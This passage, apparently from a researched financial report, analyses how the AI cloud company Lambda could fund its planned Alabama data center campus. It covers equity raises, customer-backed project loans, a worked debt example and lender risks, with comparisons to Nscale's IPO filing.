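Those ratios are fairly normal for AI cloud companies, which buy equipment worth more than the companies themselves by borrowing against their customers' promises to pay. But no customer has publicly promised to rent the Alabama campus, and until one does, Lambda will struggle to borrow most of the money.

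### The share sale and the planned listing

Lambda was seeking up to $4 billion in its last private funding round before a stock market listing, led by the investment firms Blackstone and Coatue Management, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力订单暴增至500亿美元！英伟达支持的Lambda拟融资40亿美元冲刺IPO* (2026). The $14.5 billion valuation, which comes from unnamed people who know about the talks, is Lambda's value before the new money arrives. If Lambda sold the full $4 billion of shares, it would be worth $18.5 billion, a little over half the cost of the campus.

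In August, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a smaller round of up to $3 billion, at a valuation of $12 billion or more. The reported valuation had risen by about a fifth in six weeks. News of a $35 billion contract with the AI company Anthropic broke between the two reports and probably explains much of the rise. It is unclear whether Lambda had closed the round by early December.

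According to 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级!英伟达系“新云”Lambda拟融资30亿美元 为算力版图与IPO装填“弹药* (2026), the revenue forecast comes from Lambda itself, and the listing could come as early as 2027. A listing would raise more money and require Lambda to publish audited accounts, which a private company doesn't have to do.

Lambda can't pay for the campus by selling shares alone. Raising all $33.1 billion that way at a $14.5 billion valuation would leave the existing owners with about 30 percent of the company, so Lambda has to borrow most of the money.

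### How AI cloud companies borrow so much

The borrowing starts with a contract in which a large customer agrees to rent a block of chips for around five or six years. The terms are often "take-or-pay", which means the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. Lenders can then worry less about the AI cloud company and more about whether its customer will pay. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* that, with one of its loans, Lambda was borrowing "against Microsoft’s willingness to keep paying, not against its own revenue".

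The AI cloud company usually creates a separate company to own the chips and the contract. The separate company borrows the money and gives the lenders a claim on the chips and the rent. If the deal fails, the lenders can seize everything the separate company owns, but they can't pursue the parent for the rest of the debt unless it has guaranteed the loan. The arrangement also protects the lenders, because the parent's other creditors can't easily reach the chips if the parent goes bankrupt.

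With a delayed draw term loan, lenders commit to a total and the borrower takes the money in stages as bills come due. In August, Nscale, a London-based competitor of Lambda, closed two such loans, worth up to $1.85 billion for a site in Texas and $1.2 billion for one in North Carolina. Nscale (2026) announced that both had received investment-grade ratings. The company had lost more than $1 billion in six months, so the rating agencies were presumably judging the customers behind the loans more than Nscale itself.

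Lambda could also let another company own the buildings. In Texas it plans to install its chips in a data center that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing. A similar landlord in Alabama could cover the $9 billion to $13 billion cost of the buildings, power equipment and cooling.

Landlords want long leases, though. On December 1, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year lease worth $7.2 billion, or $400 million a year, with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. If Lambda leased a building for 18 years and rented the chips inside to a customer for six, it would have to find new customers for the other 12 or pay the rent itself. Lambda would have a similar problem with its Alabama Power contract, which would probably last more than a decade.

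Nvidia or a server maker could also help by letting Lambda pay for chips several months after delivery, so that the customer's rent can start arriving before the bill is due. This supplier credit would shorten the time Lambda needs outside funding, but it wouldn't make the chips cheaper.

### An example with one building

Lambda could finance one of the four Alabama buildings separately. The building would have about 220 MW of IT power and cost about $8.3 billion, including roughly $5.5 billion for computing equipment.

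A recent Anthropic contract gives an idea of the rent. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale up to $44.6 billion over six years for about 460 MW in West Virginia, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*.

$44.6 billion ÷ 460 MW ÷ 6 years = about $16 million per MW a year

At that price, the Alabama building would earn:

220 MW × $16 million = about $3.5 billion a year

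Running the building might cost $500 million a year, including about $150 million for electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would leave about $3 billion a year for the lenders and Lambda.

If Lambda borrowed 80 percent of the cost, or $6.6 billion, at 8 percent interest and repaid it in equal annual payments over the six-year contract, it would owe about $1.43 billion a year. The building would earn about twice that. The table compares this case with lower rents and with an empty building, which might still cost $200 million a year to maintain.

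| Situation | Rent a year | After running costs | After debt payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent at $16 million per MW | $3,520 million | $3,020 million | $1,590 million |
| Rent a quarter lower | $2,640 million | $2,140 million | $710 million |
| Rent half as high | $1,760 million | $1,260 million | $170 million short |
| Building empty | None | $200 million short | $1,630 million short |

Lambda could survive a large fall in rents, which helps explain why lenders like these deals. A fixed contract also protects Lambda from falling rents while it lasts, provided the customer can pay. Lambda would be exposed if it built first and looked for a customer later, or if the customer went bankrupt and Lambda had to rent the chips to someone else.

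If the customer left after three years, Lambda would still owe $3.7 billion. If the chips lost a fifth of their original price each year, they might be worth 40 percent of what they cost, or $2.2 billion. The building and its power equipment, which cost about $2.8 billion, could cover the rest if there were a buyer. But a customer large enough to rent a whole building would be most likely to fail when demand for AI computing was weak everywhere. The chips and the building would both sell for less then, and the lenders could lose money.

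Construction delays also hurt, because customers generally don't pay for computers they can't use. Under one of Anthropic's agreements with Nscale, the rental term for each batch of capacity begins only after Anthropic accepts that batch, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). If Lambda borrowed the full $6.6 billion and opened six months late, it would owe about $265 million in interest before receiving any rent.

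The example probably makes the project look too profitable. The rent comes from a 2026 contract, which may cover newer and more expensive chips than those assumed in the $38 million per MW used to check Lambda's budget. If the building cost $60 million per MW instead, Lambda would owe its lenders about $2.3 billion a year, and it couldn't cover that if the rent were a quarter lower. Rents could also fall before Lambda signs a contract for Alabama, since the first building there isn't due to open until late 2028.

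Even if it borrowed 80 percent of the cost, Lambda would need $6.6 billion of its own money for all four buildings. That is more than the $4 billion share sale, and Lambda has other sites to pay for. Selling $6.6 billion of shares at the October valuation would give new investors about 31 percent of the company.

Lambda doesn't need all of that at once, because it would build in stages. In the example, one full building produces almost enough spare cash each year to pay Lambda's share of the next one. A late opening or a weak contract for the first building could therefore hold up the other three.

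### Who would rent the Alabama campus

Lambda has not named a customer for Red Clay. Gallagher's account of the November announcement mentions no customer or contract for the campus's computing.

Lambda has a large backlog of computing that customers have contracted to buy but that it hasn't delivered. 东方财富网 valued it at about $50 billion in October. Most of that is a reported $35 billion contract with Anthropic for the Hut 8 site in Nueces County, Texas. The report of the contract came from a single unnamed source, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026).

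Lambda's backlog is too small to include a contract for the whole Alabama campus. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, renting 870 MW for six years would cost about $84 billion. The $15 billion of Lambda's backlog that isn't for Texas would rent only about 155 MW at that price, which is less than one Alabama building. Some of that $15 billion must also come from Microsoft and other existing customers.

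A customer could have signed since October, or Lambda could be negotiating with one privately. Lambda could also rent the four buildings to different customers. But few companies could commit to even one building, which would cost more than $20 billion over six years.

Lambda could start construction without a customer. The $4 billion share sale would cover one building without its chips, which would cost about $2.8 billion, if Lambda were willing to spend most of the money on it. Breaking ground in early 2027 therefore wouldn't prove Lambda had the money to finish. A mortgage on the site would be stronger evidence, because it would mean a lender had examined the project and agreed to finance at least part of it. Mortgages normally appear in the same county records as deeds.

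### What Lambda has financed so far

Lambda has used this kind of borrowing before, on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 it signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. In August 2026 it raised about $1 billion in short-term debt, arranged by JPMorgan, to buy chips that Microsoft will lease. Two weeks earlier it had borrowed $917 million against a contract with Nvidia, Stanciuc reported.

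Lambda has also announced a $1 billion secured credit facility, an expansion of one from August 2025. The three together total about $2.9 billion, or 9 percent of the cost of the Alabama campus, and each alone would pay for about an eighth of one building.

The Texas project will probably need money first. It covers roughly 350 MW, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). Hut 8 is developing the building, but Lambda would still have to spend $8 billion to $10 billion on computing equipment, at $23 million to $28 million per MW. That is about three times as much as the loans above.

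If Lambda finances its Texas project and Anthropic starts paying on time, lenders will have a much better reason to fund the Alabama data center. If the Texas project goes badly, Lambda might have to use money from its share sale to rescue it.

Lambda's other sites are a weaker guide to whether it can run a gigawatt campus. Red Clay would have about 36 times as much IT power as the planned Kansas City site, if that site's 24 MW also counts only IT power. The Oklahoma data center will also need chips and lenders.

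### What Nscale's filing shows

Nscale filed for a New York stock market listing on September 18, so it had to publish details that Lambda hasn't. Investors valued it at $14.6 billion in March, almost the same as Lambda's valuation in October. Nscale had signed far more business than it was running, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) and EconoTimes.

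| Measure | Active or deployed | Active and contracted | Share already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of contracts | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5 percent |
| AI chips | 25,000 | 461,000 | 5 percent |

Nscale has 1.37 GW of active and contracted capacity, more than Lambda plans for Alabama. If Nscale's working chips use a proportional share of that, it has only about 75 MW running.

The gap exists partly because a contract counts in full as soon as the customer signs, possibly years before any chips run (Dina, 2026, *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog*). Nscale's contracts last 5.7 years on average and would bring in about $18 billion a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. But in the first half of 2026, Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million and lost $1.02 billion.

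Lambda has a much larger working business than Nscale. Its backlog is about 33 times its expected revenue for the year, while Nscale's contracts are worth nearly 370 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. Lenders can therefore judge Lambda more by its existing operations.

Nscale's experience is still a warning for Alabama. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's agreements with Anthropic account for $44.6 billion of its contracts, but that it had no committed financing for those agreements when it filed. At $38 million per MW, the 460 MW that Anthropic wants would cost about $17.5 billion to build and equip. A week after the filing, Nscale announced $3.36 billion from convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. That would cover about a fifth of the cost, but the company didn't specify whether the money was for Anthropic's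 capacity.

A signed customer makes large loans possible but doesn't guarantee them. Lambda is at an earlier stage in Alabama, where it has announced the building cost but hasn't named a customer. If it signs one, lenders could take months to commit the money.

### The risks for lenders

Lambda depends heavily on a few customers. The reported Anthropic contract makes up about 70 percent of its backlog. At Nscale, Anthropic and Microsoft account for up to $88.4 billion, or about 85 percent, of the $103.4 billion in contracts.

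Several AI cloud companies share the same customers. Anthropic has agreed to spend a combined total of nearly $80 billion with Lambda and Nscale. Microsoft also has a five-year, $19.4 billion contract with Nebius, another AI cloud company. When a fund lends to all three, most of its money still depends on two customers, so its risk is less spread out than its managers may think. If Anthropic cut its spending, Lambda and Nscale would both have unused capacity, and their competition for new customers would push down rents.

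Nvidia's role is harder to judge because it invests in Lambda, sells it chips and buys computing from it. It also owns part of Cloverleaf. Dina reported in August that Nvidia's equity commitments across the industry had passed $40 billion for the year and that most recipients spend much of the money on Nvidia hardware. This circular spending can make demand for AI chips look stronger than it is.

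Defenders of such deals usually argue that a supplier can sensibly invest in its customers if there is real demand for what those customers sell. Hudson River Trading, a Wall Street trading firm, rents chips from Lambda and has no obvious reason to support Nvidia's sales. In a crisis, Nvidia might also protect its stake by sending Lambda scarce chips or accepting late payment, but it has no known obligation to do so. In a severe downturn in AI spending, Lambda could lose Nvidia as an investor, a generous supplier and a customer at the same time.

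The evidence on lenders' caution is mixed. Companies worldwide had raised more than $400 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by late August, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc cited. In February, investors offered Nscale more than it needed for a $1.4 billion loan backed by chips (Nscale, 2026). But Dina wrote that debt markets had begun to charge for the risk of circular spending. JPMorgan's investors lent to Lambda only for a short period, which limits their exposure to aging chips.

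Nscale's share sale will also test investor demand before Lambda's own listing. Rijo reported that Nscale had not yet listed a price as of mid-November. Weak demand for Nscale's shares could lower the price Lambda gets for its own or delay its listing past 2027, just when it needs cash for Alabama. Some of the earliest bills would come before any rent, including the upfront commitments Lambda has promised for its power supply.

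Lenders seem most comfortable with deals of $1 billion to $3 billion that have a known customer. Borrowing 80 percent of the cost of Red Clay would take about nine loans of $3 billion each, spread over roughly five years. Lambda could start before arranging them all, but lenders could then finance the first building in 2027 and refuse the fourth in 2030.
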